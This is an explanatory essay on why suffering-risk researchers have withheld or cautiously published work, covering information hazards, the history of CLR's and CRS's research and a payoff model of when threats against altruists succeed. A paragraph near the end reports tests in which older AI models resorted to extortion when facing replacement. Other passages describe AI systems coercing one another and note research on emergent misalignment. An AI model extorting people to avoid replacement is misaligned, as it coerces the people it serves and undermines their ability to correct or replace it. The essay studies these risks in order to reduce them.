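# Information-hazard restraint in suffering-risk research

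## Suffering risks and information hazards

Suffering risks (s-risks) are possible future events that would cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. An information hazard is a danger that comes from spreading true information. The few researchers who study s-risks have long worried that their subject might be an information hazard, because describing a terrible outcome, or how to cause it, might make it more likely. Partly for that reason, they have left some of their work unpublished and promoted the rest cautiously.

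### What counts as a suffering risk

The usual definition of s-risks comes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), which defines them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Althaus and Gloor credit the writer Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in 2013. "Significant" here means significant relative to the suffering one should expect the future to contain. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains that this expected amount is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability, and includes only suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over.

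In *A typology of s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2018) uses a more concrete threshold. The suffering must exceed today's total by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming falls short of that, although it kills about 70 billion land animals a year by DiGiovanni's figures. S-risk researchers still often cite it as a smaller-scale precedent for what they fear.

Althaus and Gloor wanted a term separate from "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. They objected that this definition groups an empty universe with a universe full of misery. In their example, a future already holds 10^35 happy individuals and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The unhappy are one in ten billion, so civilisation has kept nearly all of its potential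 and the event is not an existential risk. It is still an s-risk, because there are about a quadrillion times as many unhappy individuals as there are people now alive.

How much priority s-risks deserve depends on values as well as forecasts. People who hold a suffering-focused ethics, which gives special priority to reducing suffering, tend to put s-risks first. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets whose possible outcomes are all the futures that might follow. The tickets are worth buying, by a given person's values, only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds the rate at which that person would trade one for the other.

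There are good reasons to think s-risks are unlikely. DiGiovanni grants that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction, that there is no direct evidence for them, and that most intelligent agents would have reasons to shape the future around goals other than suffering. The usual reply is that s-risks could arise in many unrelated ways, so the chance of at least one may be fairly high even if each scenario is unlikely. This reply works only if the individual probabilities are not all tiny, and nobody has a good way to measure them.

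Baumann sorts s-risks by what causes the suffering:

- **Incidental** s-risks are side effects. A future economy might run on artificial minds that can suffer, simply because that was the cheapest way to get the work done.
- **Agential** s-risks involve an agent who causes suffering on purpose, such as a sadistic dictator with very advanced technology.
- **Natural** s-risks involve no powerful agent at all. The hunger, disease and predation that wild animals endure on Earth might also occur on a great many other planets.

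The category of suffering depends on its cause. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, the animals' suffering there would be incidental rather than natural. Baumann is least worried about natural suffering because astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere and there is little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering to appear.

### Why threats stand apart

Some agential s-risks would come from cruelty, hatred of another group or a desire for revenge. A party can make a threat without any of these motives. It promises to harm something another party values unless that party complies, and it may have no interest in the harm itself. Althaus and Gloor made this point in one sentence in 2016, writing that when only one side in a conflict is compassionate, the other could use the prospect of terrible outcomes for extortion.

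*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on Baumann's website, gives a harmless example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. She would gain nothing from Bob's ruin. She threatens his money because he cares about losing it, and if he didn't, she would have to threaten something else he cared about. In the cases that worry s-risk researchers, the target cares about the suffering of others.

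Compassion helps reduce suffering that is a by-product of some other goal, because people who care about the victims press for change, and a producer who has nothing against a painless method may adopt one once it is cheap enough. Compassion can have the opposite effect when someone threatens to cause suffering. A threatener has no use for a painless method, because the prospect of pain is what might move the target. The more the target cares about suffering, the more effective the threat is, at least where the threatener expects the target to give way. Wider concern for suffering could therefore reduce one class of s-risk and worsen another. A threatener also has a reason to choose whatever the target would find worst, whereas the severity of a by-product depends on the process that causes it.

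Much of this literature concerns advanced AI, because AI systems might one day bargain with one another while controlling enormous resources. DiGiovanni describes how AI systems with different goals could fail to compromise and some could do harm as a tactic, causing mass suffering that none of them wanted. This outcome would be worse for every party than a deal, so they would all have a motive to avoid it. Human states have the same motive to avoid war, however, and political scientists have long studied why rational parties fight anyway. DiGiovanni expects the same causes to apply to AI systems, to the extent that they behave like rational players of a game.

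Threats dominate the discussion of secrecy because publication could plausibly affect them. An essay on extortion might give an idea to someone looking for leverage, whereas writing about predation on a distant planet would not alter it. This focus does not establish that threats are the most likely or the largest source of astronomical suffering. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls them only "an important form of agential s-risks", and his typology treats the distribution of future suffering across the different kinds as an open question. (A surrogate goal is one that an agent adopts so that threats will be aimed at something whose loss does little real harm.)

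### Information hazards

The term "information hazard" comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. A false rumour that a safe medicine causes cancer can do great damage, but it is not an information hazard in his sense. S-risk scenarios are speculative and most will presumably never happen, but they can still contain true information, for instance that a certain kind of pressure would work on a certain kind of target. So a researcher who withholds a paper as an information hazard is not conceding that it is mistaken. If anything, the worry grows with the quality of the analysis. Fiction about malicious machines falls outside the definition, even if it influences the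 AI systems that developers train on it.

Bostrom lists dozens of hazards, but only a handful matter for s-risk research. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that creates a risk even without a detailed specification. He contrasts it with a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The idea of using fission to make a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needed, and a demonstration that it is possible might encourage others to try. Nearly all the hazards in s-risk research are idea hazards. The field has no equivalent of the pathogen's sequence, which a laboratory could keep secret while discussing the rest in public, and a short summary may reveal as much as the full paper.

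An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea, even one that is already in print. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to find out which would work best. When defenders focus their public discussion on their own greatest weaknesses, they do part of that search for the adversary. If they talk mainly about attacks with viruses, for example, they may signal that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. The discussion makes the idea more salient, meaning that it comes to mind more readily as an option. This matters because a person can know that something is possible and still never think of it when deciding what to do.

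The fact that information is already public therefore does not settle whether to publish more. Secrecy also attracts attention, so the concept of an information hazard is not a simple instruction to keep quiet. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it.

Bostrom defines a *commitment hazard* as the risk that obtaining information will reduce one's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. Blackmail, his plainest example, cannot begin until the victim believes that the blackmailer holds something damaging, so ignorance protects her. He also describes the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold cannot reliably swerve at the last moment, so a rational opponent who sees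 the blindfold will give way. Taking it off would give the driver more information but a worse position. The analogous fear about s-risks is that studying threats closely could make a person, or an AI system, easier to threaten.

Information can also hurt the reader directly, without anyone misusing it. Bostrom calls this a *psychological reaction hazard* and gives the example of a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter telling her arrives before she dies, she will spend her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. S-risk research carries this kind of hazard. Althaus and Gloor observe that working against future dystopias means regularly contemplating vast suffering, which is often demotivating and may result in depression. Writers can reduce the harm by using dry prose instead of vivid description and by putting a warning at the top so that readers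 can stop. Neither measure prevents a malicious reader from misusing the information.

Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as though it did not exist, and he did not offer the catalogue as a case for secrecy. People can also put less effort into certain lines of research, change how they present a finding, or publish more when partial knowledge is the danger. He noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He declined to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, so s-risk researchers can use his paper to name the hazards they fear but not to decide how much weight to give them.

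### The research groups

Two small organisations work mainly on reducing suffering, and their research centres on s-risks. The older began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, according to *Center on Long-Term Risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) For years the institute was part of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which coordinated the movement in the German-speaking countries until it handed that task to others in 2018. Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced the present name, usually abbreviated to CLR, after a move to London; the legal entities kept the name EAF. The staff left "suffering" out of the new name because they had found that academics tend to associate the word with direct charity or activism. CLR is now a registered charity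 in England and Wales. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes its research as chiefly about how to reduce conflict and promote cooperation in interactions that involve powerful AI systems. CLR was seeking $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget.

The other group is the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which Baumann co-founded and whose researchers include the writer Magnus Vinding. It offers its books and essays for free and runs an introductory fellowship on s-risks. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a target of $200,000 and reported that all its funding came from individual donors. The two groups have overlapped; CLR published Baumann's essay on surrogate goals on its blog.

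Neither group treats the existence of s-risks as a secret. The Center for Reducing Suffering even lists coercion and retaliation among highly capable AI systems in a public appeal for donations. The groups disagree with critics, and sometimes among themselves, about how much detail to publish, how actively to promote it and to whom. These decisions depend on when discussing a terrible possibility makes it more likely and when it helps prevent it. For example, an analysis of how extortion works could help AI designers make it fail, but it could also help someone attempt it.

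## What researchers withheld and what they published, 2011 to 2026

### The open period

Research on s-risks began in public. In December 2011, before the subject had a settled name, Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* described how the spread of life and computation into space could multiply suffering, for example if an advanced civilisation simulated enormous numbers of minds. Tomasik also thought the largest source of suffering might be something nobody has thought of. In the current version, last revised in 2019, he estimates a chance of about 70% that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents. Anyone can download the essay, and there is a Spanish translation.

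None of these scenarios depends on a threat, so later worries about extortion hardly apply to them. Tomasik did ask for another kind of restraint, arguing that people who care most about suffering should bargain with supporters of space colonisation instead of fighting them, partly to avoid becoming "a despised group".

Up to 2016, one aim of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was to create basic awareness of s-risks among effective altruists, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022). A 2016 paper by Althaus and Gloor, subtitled "A Neglected Priority", served the same aim. In the paper, which CLR published under its earlier name, the Foundational Research Institute, Althaus and Gloor complained that people rarely discuss s-risks and often underestimate them. In 2022, CLR described drawing attention to s-risks as a possible harm.

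Max Daniel (2017) presented the idea for the institute in *S-risks*, a talk at Effective Altruism Global in Boston for people who were new to the concept. The institute put a recording and written notes online. When a reader of the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Plans for 2019* (2018) asked for evidence that the research was useful, EAF's reply mentioned that the talk had been well received on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

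Work on threats began more privately. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Research*, the list of public output from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). About a year later, in 2017, Baumann wrote the first public post about them and coined the term there. His essay on the subject was a runner-up for a prize in AI alignment. In 2021, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer published a formal treatment of a more general idea, the *safe Pareto improvement*, which is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the bargaining goes. CLR does not say whether anyone thought the original proposal dangerous or whether Oesterheld had just not written it up for outsiders.

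### Private circulation

CLR says that in 2017 its researchers began sharing their work with others who study the long-term future, and that this culminated in a series of workshops in 2019. EAF ran three that year. Junior researchers met in Berlin in March. In May, 21 researchers from AI laboratories and leading institutes, including DeepMind and OpenAI, met in the San Francisco Bay Area to discuss how to prevent "disvalue" from AI. A group of junior and experienced people met near London in November. EAF gave the participants nine internal articles and working papers on conflict involving AI, and sent its first research newsletter to about 70 researchers.

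The field went only partly quiet at this point. The workshops let more people see unpublished drafts, and EAF invited anyone who wanted to comment on others to get in touch. Around the end of the year, EAF also published a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, in which it said that strategic threats might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. The general subject of threats was therefore public, while the nine papers stayed with the workshop participants.

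After feedback from others in effective altruism, EAF reduced its public moral advocacy and moved towards research. In 2019 it adopted guidelines for writing about pessimistic views of the future, which dealt more with tone and the danger of violence than with extortion.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) did not describe the nine papers as dangerous. In its review of the year, it admitted falling short of its goals for written research, including papers meant only for peers. The year before, it had listed among its mistakes not doing enough to consolidate its internal research and publish an agenda, which would probably have improved coordination inside and outside the organisation. Because EAF regretted not publishing this work, it was presumably not trying to hide it.

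In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) attributed most of its success in 2020 to long-term capacity and "internal research progress, rather than public research dissemination". It still listed ten public items, including an essay by its researcher Anni Leskelä on commitment and credibility among several AI systems. CLR staff spoke at seven organisations, including OpenAI, but the pandemic prevented any workshops. CLR expected to continue sharing its work through "targeted channels".

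Work on malevolent actors at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) shows how hard it is to tell restraint from delay. In early 2020 Althaus and Baumann published an essay on such actors, meaning people with strongly sadistic, psychopathic or narcissistic traits who might gain great power. CLR then did further work internally and planned to publish parts of it in 2021, along with a post on how AI systems might come to have suffering as a goal in itself. None of the twelve research reports that its staff published in 2021 covers either topic. *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* attributes the slow progress in this area to the illness of a key staff member for most of the year. Still, CLR's plan to publish "parts of" the work on malevolent actors suggests that it never meant to publish all of it, and it did not explain how it would choose which parts.

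At the end of 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) seemed to be leaning towards more openness. Jesse Clifton, one of its research leads, wanted to produce more rigorous accounts of agential s-risks, to get criticism from outside researchers and to teach newcomers. CLR also thought it might try podcasts, forum posts and public talks once it had revisited its communication strategy.

### The footnote of 2022

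The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gave its plainest statement of restraint a year later, in a footnote: "We consider raising the salience of s-risks as potentially harmful." CLR said that much of its research therefore remains unpublished, which makes it difficult to give the public a coherent review of its progress. CLR attached the footnote to the question of whether researchers had made relevant progress, once for each of two groups of researchers.

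CLR was worried about salience, so its concern was close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. CLR's sentence covers s-risks in general, although the usual argument for silence concerns threats. CLR did not say whether it feared malicious people, future AI systems or someone else, how greater salience would lead to harm, or how likely it thought such harm was.

The same review contains the closest thing to a figure for how much research CLR kept back. CLR's Causes of Conflict group, seven people led by Clifton, had not shared a "significant majority" of the year's research with its target audiences. CLR added that much of the unshared research was unfinished, so this does not show that CLR held back most of its work as too dangerous to release, even when read with the footnote. The group was still evaluating possible interventions and testing language models, and it planned to put the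 results into summaries for outside contacts, forum posts or academic papers.

The figure also covers only one group in one year. CLR's target audience was mainly AI safety researchers and others concerned with the long-term future, and it had already shared some internal documents with individuals among them. Fear of publicity could still explain part of the gap, because CLR usually reached these readers by posting on public forums, and a paper too sensitive to post there would miss most of them. CLR did not separate hazardous from unfinished work in its unpublished research, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it withheld on purpose.

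The explanation is clearer for some of the research. Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked outside Clifton's group, had accumulated "a large number of unpublished ideas to be written up". Many of these concerned *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the theory that cooperating gives an agent evidence that similar agents elsewhere in the universe are cooperating too. Some of the work was meant only for colleagues, but CLR regretted that it had not done better at getting the rest to readers. Kokotajlo left for OpenAI that year with a document on the subject still listed as forthcoming.

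Tristan Cook, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), planned to model the spread of information hazards in 2023. CLR's list of outputs for that year includes no such model, so Cook may have dropped the project, left it unfinished or kept the results private.

### Public introductions

Despite the footnote, CLR published DiGiovanni's guide to s-risks for beginners in 2023 and promoted it on the Effective Altruism Forum as an updated introduction. The guide raises the possibility of deliberate harm, which it compares to the systematic cruelty of past dictators. It also reports the hypothesis that the most likely foreseeable causes of s-risks are agents with very advanced technology who are willing to cause massive suffering to achieve their goals.

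A beginner's guide is meant to raise the salience of s-risks, so the footnote is hard to take literally. The most charitable interpretation is that CLR cared about who was paying attention and how much detail they saw. On that reading, a general introduction for altruists might be worth the risk, while a technical paper on how threats work would not be. That distinction is reasonable, but CLR did not draw it in the footnote.

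The Center for Reducing Suffering sought a wider audience. Baumann had published an introductory book, *Avoiding the Worst*, in 2022. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2023) reported that it had released a professionally recorded audiobook, with a captioned version free on YouTube. It also reported that two prominent effective altruist organisations, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, had added the book to their public resources. Baumann appeared on several podcasts, including that of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. The center also started a newsletter and a web page for newcomers, and planned a video course on s-risks for 2024.

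The two approaches came from people who worked closely together. Baumann sat on CLR's board in 2022, when both the book and the footnote appeared. These colleagues could evidently campaign publicly about s-risks in general while leaving research on particular ones unpublished.

In 2024 an educational animation channel from outside the field released a video about s-risks, based on a script that had won its writing contest. Several writers whose work it drew on gave comments. Its scenarios involve tyrants, cruel industries and suffering computer programs, and it mentions coercion only in passing. One viewer was surprised that the video left out conflict between advanced AI systems, since CLR treats it as a priority. The omission fits a policy of keeping threats out of popular material, but there is no sign that anyone asked for it, and a short video has to leave most things out.

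### The record since 2023

Clifton (2023), by then CLR's executive director, wrote in his annual review that most of that year's research on commitment races and safe Pareto improvements was "non-public". (In a *commitment race*, each party hurries to bind itself to a bargaining position before the others do.) He did not describe the work as hazardous. He wrote that CLR had built up "a lot of research debt" and that, for at least the first half of 2024, it would prioritize turning internal progress into something it could share. One planned product was a manual to help overseers of advanced AI systems prevent those systems from locking in catastrophic bargaining policies.

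CLR or its parent organisation reported a backlog of writing in its reviews of 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2023, but gave salience as a reason only in the 2022 review. This is some evidence that ordinary delay accounts for much of the unpublished work. It is not conclusive, because researchers who expect that a paper will never be made public have less reason to finish it, and outsiders cannot distinguish this from a shortage of time.

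The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) then turned towards research that outsiders could assess. In its *2025 Plans*, it committed most of its research to an "externally legible" programme of experiments on language models, partly to build its reputation and its ties with AI laboratories. Taylor (2025), in *Summer Update 2025*, noted that a CLR researcher had been a lead author of the original paper on emergent misalignment, a well-known result in which models trained on a narrow bad behaviour begin to misbehave much more widely.

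CLR's conceptual research remained more private. One strand concerns when an attempt to reduce s-risks would reliably do good and when it would backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) reported that much of this work "remains non-public" and had mainly supported its other research, though it released a memo summarising part of the work. Experiments on whether certain kinds of training make AI systems spiteful were "not yet published", which implies delay. CLR had also written up parts of its older work on the overseers' manual for collaborators, two years after Clifton promised a draft. The main text of the 2025 review gives no reason for keeping any of this private.

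By 2026 a good deal more was public. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists 140 public outputs since 2009, including nine for 2022, five for 2023, seven for 2024, eight for 2025 and fifteen for 2026 so far. Short forum posts count the same as journal articles in this list, and it doesn't measure how much work remains unpublished. It does show a change in one sensitive area, safe Pareto improvements. Six of the fifteen outputs for 2026 concern this topic, and three years earlier Clifton had said that most of the work on it was non-public.

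CLR also began to teach that topic to outsiders. In February 2026 it invited some to a workshop on proposals that AI companies might adopt, and in April it published a research agenda that took account of their criticism. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) advertised a four-week online course for August, open to applicants who had never engaged with its research. Some material was still available only by invitation. For example, a public guide to testing AI models for bad bargaining behaviour offered to invite possible collaborators to a private code repository.

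CLR no longer seems to state the policy of restraint. Clifton did not repeat the footnote in 2023, and it is missing from the main text of the 2025 review and from the summer updates of 2025 and 2026. CLR's *Transparency*, which the group updated in October 2026, lists "conducting and publishing research" among its charitable purposes. Neither that page nor CLR's *About us* mentions an exception for hazardous work. But CLR has not retracted the footnote in any of these places, and it still keeps some research private. It may have changed its mind about salience, or it may still hold the view and see no benefit in publicizing it.

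The norm also persists outside CLR's official documents. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, an undated forum post, argues for talking openly about s-risks. One commenter recommended keeping "roughly the current level of caution". The commenter thought reasonable people could disagree about openness, but wanted sceptics to discuss their doubts privately with more worried people before arguing publicly. The poster replied that they had already done so and had heard nothing that changed their mind.

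## The case for silence about threats and extortion

The case for silence starts from a claim by the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) that strategic threats against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". EAF meant threats from powerful AI systems or from people using AI. Expected suffering is weighted by probability, so a source can rank near the top and still be very unlikely. If EAF is right, even a small increase in the chance of such threats would be very bad, and published research on how threats work might cause such an increase.

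EAF gave no numbers, and not everyone is as worried. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. It adds that this is hard to know when fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks. A supporter of silence can accept a low estimate if the harm would be large enough for small changes in probability to matter. But the same reasoning applies to research that makes threats less likely. High stakes are a reason to care about the effect of publishing, but whether that effect is good or bad depends on how threats work.

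### When a threat pays

A threat is a gamble on how the victim will respond. Suppose the threatener gains G if the victim concedes, and pays C to carry out the threat if the victim refuses. C includes the direct cost of doing the harm and, as Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, points out, sometimes a risk of retaliation or legal action. If p is the probability that the victim concedes, a threatener who always follows through can expect a payoff of

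pG − (1 − p)C.

Making no threat earns nothing. The threat therefore pays when pG exceeds (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (G + C).

If G is 10 and C is 40, the threshold is 40/50, or 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured G or C for any threat that could cause an s-risk.

| Chance of concession (p) | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 36 | −35 |
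| 0.70 | 7 | 12 | −5 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 6 | +2.5 |

A modest rise in p, from 0.7 to 0.85, turns a losing threat into a profitable one. The threat is a very bad bet against a victim with a credible policy of refusal, here one who gives in 10% of the time.

The earlier example of Alice and Bob fits the same formula. Alice demands $1,000, and ruining Bob would cost her $500, so she expects to profit from the threat if she thinks the chance he will give in is above one third. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds a button that lets Bob destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it after an attack, Alice's cost of carrying out the threat rises to $2,500 and her threshold rises to about 71%.

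The economist Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied a threshold of this kind to nuclear war. He asked how likely Soviet leaders would have to consider an American attack before they preferred to strike first, and he called that probability their "critical risk". He wanted a wide margin between the leaders' situation and the point at which they would strike, to protect against miscalculation, sudden changes in circumstances and impulsive decisions. The same reasoning applies to extortion. One careless article will hardly matter if a threatener puts the chance of concession at 0.1, but it might if the threatener puts it at 0.78.

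An author usually cannot tell which of these situations applies. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a case in which only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out a threat, for example because the loss depends on damage to its reputation or on how third parties would react. A researcher deciding whether to publish would have to guess the payoffs of unknown people, or of machines that do not exist yet.

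The formula rests on the strong assumption that the threatener is sure to follow through. Once the victim has refused, carrying out the threat costs C and gains nothing. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, called this the built-in implausibility of threats. He described several ways to overcome it, including making an irrevocable commitment and appearing to be irrational. People find such commitments hard to make. As Clifton observes, a threatener typically can't ask the courts to lock them up for failing to carry out a threat. He expects that advanced AI systems could change this, because they may be able to modify themselves and verify parts of one another's internal workings. If so, the formula may describe some future threateners better than it describes most human ones.

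The threatener acts on a belief about p, the probability that the victim will concede, and that belief may be wrong. The threatened harm occurs only if the victim refuses. Suppose the threatener in the table believes that p is 0.85 when it is really 0.1. They make the threat, expecting to come out ahead, and have to carry it out nine times in ten. Both sides would have been better off if the threatener had known the true value. A researcher who wants to prevent suffering should fear this mistake more than almost anything else in the model, and careless writing could cause it. An essay that dwells on how unbearable a threat would be may lead threateners to believe that people like its author would give in, even if they would not.

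### What publication could change

The formula applies only to people who have thought of making the threat, and the most direct effect of publication is to increase their number. This is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. It could lead someone to try a threat that was already profitable but that nobody had considered, without any change in p, G or C.

Publication could also reveal the victim's values to a threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists conditions that affect extortion, including whether the victim can misrepresent what she cares about and how easily a threatener could find out the truth. Research on s-risks makes misrepresentation harder because researchers state under their own names that they care about suffering more than almost anything else, and often explain which kinds they consider worst. The same essay warns that people who spread their values make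 extortionists more likely to target those values instead of someone else's. It describes this as a possible drawback of moral advocacy in general, so even writing that never mentions threats could have this effect.

People with the same values can differ in their readiness to concede. Two people can care equally about a hostage, for example, even if only one of them would ever pay a ransom. Anyone who studies threats seriously has to ask whether conceding is sometimes the better choice, and might honestly conclude that it is. That conclusion would be useful to a potential victim in private, but publishing it would raise every reader's estimate of p. Bostrom uses the term *enemy hazard* for the risk that an adversary becomes stronger by obtaining information, and he notes that a defender's own research can produce that information. His example is military research, where blueprints and tactics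 leak and a country ends up facing its own inventions.

A publication could also lower the threatener's estimate of C, the cost of carrying out a threat, by revealing that third parties would not care enough to retaliate or by describing a less costly way to apply the same pressure. In the illustrative example, halving C from 40 to 20 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to about 0.67, so a threat with a 0.7 chance of success becomes profitable.

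Strategists have already found ways to make threats less harmful to the threatener. Bostrom recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance". A nuclear first strike would do so much harm to the state launching it that hardly anyone would believe a threat to launch one. A state risks much less by raising the chance of war somewhat, for instance by starting a small conventional clash, and an opponent is more likely to take that threat seriously. Schelling's idea is general and can be stated in a sentence. Bostrom does not suggest that publishing it caused any particular crisis, but the example shows that pure theory can improve a threatener's options without any new technology.

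G is probably the hardest for researchers to influence, since it depends mainly on what the victim owns or controls.

All of these changes could also go the other way. A paper could persuade threateners that victims will refuse, or that everyone else will punish them. Supporters of silence have to explain why the harmful effects should usually be larger, and one reason comes from work on scientific publishing. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and distribute it online. But publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone protect themselves against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe place much misuse of AI closer to the centrifuge case, because it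 exploits ordinary social habits, such as recognizing people by their voices, that are useful and very hard to change.

Threats against altruistic values exploit the victim's concern for others, a weakness that altruists would not want to remove. Researchers have proposed partial remedies, such as surrogate goals for AI systems, but these protect no one until developers adopt them, whereas a threatener can use an idea as soon as they have read it. This delay is the best reason to think that publishing research on threats would help attackers first, though it applies much less to findings that are themselves remedies.

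### Malicious people, strategic actors and AI systems

Publication affects different readers differently. Some people want to cause suffering for its own sake. For them, C may be very small, or even negative if they enjoy carrying out the threat. When C is negative, a threat has a positive expected payoff at any value of p, so a policy of refusal doesn't deter them. Such people have little need of threats, since they could do the harm without asking for anything, but publication could give them the idea.

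DiGiovanni reports that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, which suggests that people who want to cause suffering may be unusually good at gaining power. He also discusses people who would inflict suffering as punishment. Indiscriminate cruelty is rare, but many people feel that someone who breaks a fundamental moral rule deserves to suffer more than deterrence requires, and they might find it easy to carry out a threat against a group they despised. Some threateners also benefit from following through. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of a mafia member, who may gain respect by doing so, though it says that carrying out threats probably damages the threatener's standing in most cases.

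The formula best fits strategic actors, who have no interest in the suffering itself, so anything that changes their beliefs about p or C could change their behaviour. A text on *credible commitments* from the University of California, San Diego, explains that a threat burdens the person who made it when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. It also says that threats work best for deterring people from doing something, while promises generally work better for getting them to do it. Extortion usually aims to get someone to do something, so a strategic actor who wants something from an altruist might often do better to offer a trade. An altruist who is willing to trade is in this respect a less attractive target for extortion.

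Publication is more likely to alert strategic actors to a new source of leverage, compassion for distant or artificial minds, than to the idea of coercion itself. Governments have employed people to study coercion since at least the time of Ellsberg's lecture, and criminals have always practised it. But they may not have considered using this compassion as leverage, because few people feel it strongly today.

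Future AI systems might be strategic actors with unusual abilities. Clifton expects that the losses from failed bargaining could grow massively with the parties' power, and he is also concerned about commitment races between them. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that two standard causes of war are especially likely between AI systems and people. Each side may misjudge the other, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and each may be unable to make promises that the other trusts. In the model, misjudgement leads to threats that the threatener has to carry out.

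Silence may do little to stop AI systems from thinking of extortion. LawAI, a legal research institute, discusses tests by the AI company Anthropic in which several older models resorted to extortion when they faced replacement. These were ordinary chatbot models, far weaker than the systems that worry s-risk researchers, and they did not need to be taught about altruists' special vulnerabilities. A much more capable system would presumably work out the strategy for itself if it had a reason to. Publication might still affect how readily a model makes threats, because developers train models on public text.

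The strength of the argument depends on the audience. Malicious people might gain an idea they lacked, but few of them could use it on a vast scale. Future AI systems might have that power, but they are the least likely to need an essay to think of the idea. A strategic human with advanced technology falls somewhere between the two, and the main danger with such a person is that publication would change their estimate of how an altruist would respond to a threat.

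### The argument from irreversibility

A researcher who withholds a paper can still publish it later, but they cannot take it back once it is published, because readers remember it, other websites copy it and AI developers may already have added it to their training data. This gives even an undecided researcher a reason to wait while they learn more about who might misuse the work and whether anyone has found a defence.

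The argument is stronger here because the harm could also be permanent. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) describes the worst s-risks as outcomes that lock many future beings into intense misery. Publishing too early might therefore be a mistake that no later generation could correct, while publishing too late, on this view, usually loses time that can be partly made up.

OpenAI applied similar reasoning to a language model in 2019. As Shevlane and Dafoe recount, the company at first withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, under a policy it called "staged release", because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. But the option to wait is less useful when someone else can release the same thing, and two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to demonstrate that replication was easy.

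S-risk research is better placed in this respect because very few people do it. If they agree to be careful, they may be able to withhold information for years. CLR's recent publications on safe Pareto improvements also show that private research on bargaining can become public later.

But waiting can also be irreversible. Clifton asks whether engineers will have to make some choices about transparency between AI systems early in the systems' development. If so, a paper on safer bargaining published after those choices may be useless. This concern grows as AI becomes more capable and applies most to research that developers would need. A study of how vulnerable altruists are has no comparable deadline.

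The argument from irreversibility supports a delay that ends in a review, but not withholding papers indefinitely, which takes less effort and looks the same from outside. If no one decides what evidence would justify release, or when to reconsider the question, a temporary delay becomes permanent suppression without anyone having argued for it. CLR's 2022 footnote stated no such condition.

### What the argument needs

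In the model, a victim is best protected when the threatener believes she will refuse. Complete silence would give up this protection, because a secret policy of refusal cannot create that belief. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that a potential victim can make her refusal more believable by announcing that she will never give in, since she would then lose credibility by conceding. The essay cites the United States' public policy against paying ransoms to terrorists. In the illustrative example, a believable announcement that lowers p from 0.7 to 0.1 reduces the threatener's expected payoff from −5 to −35.

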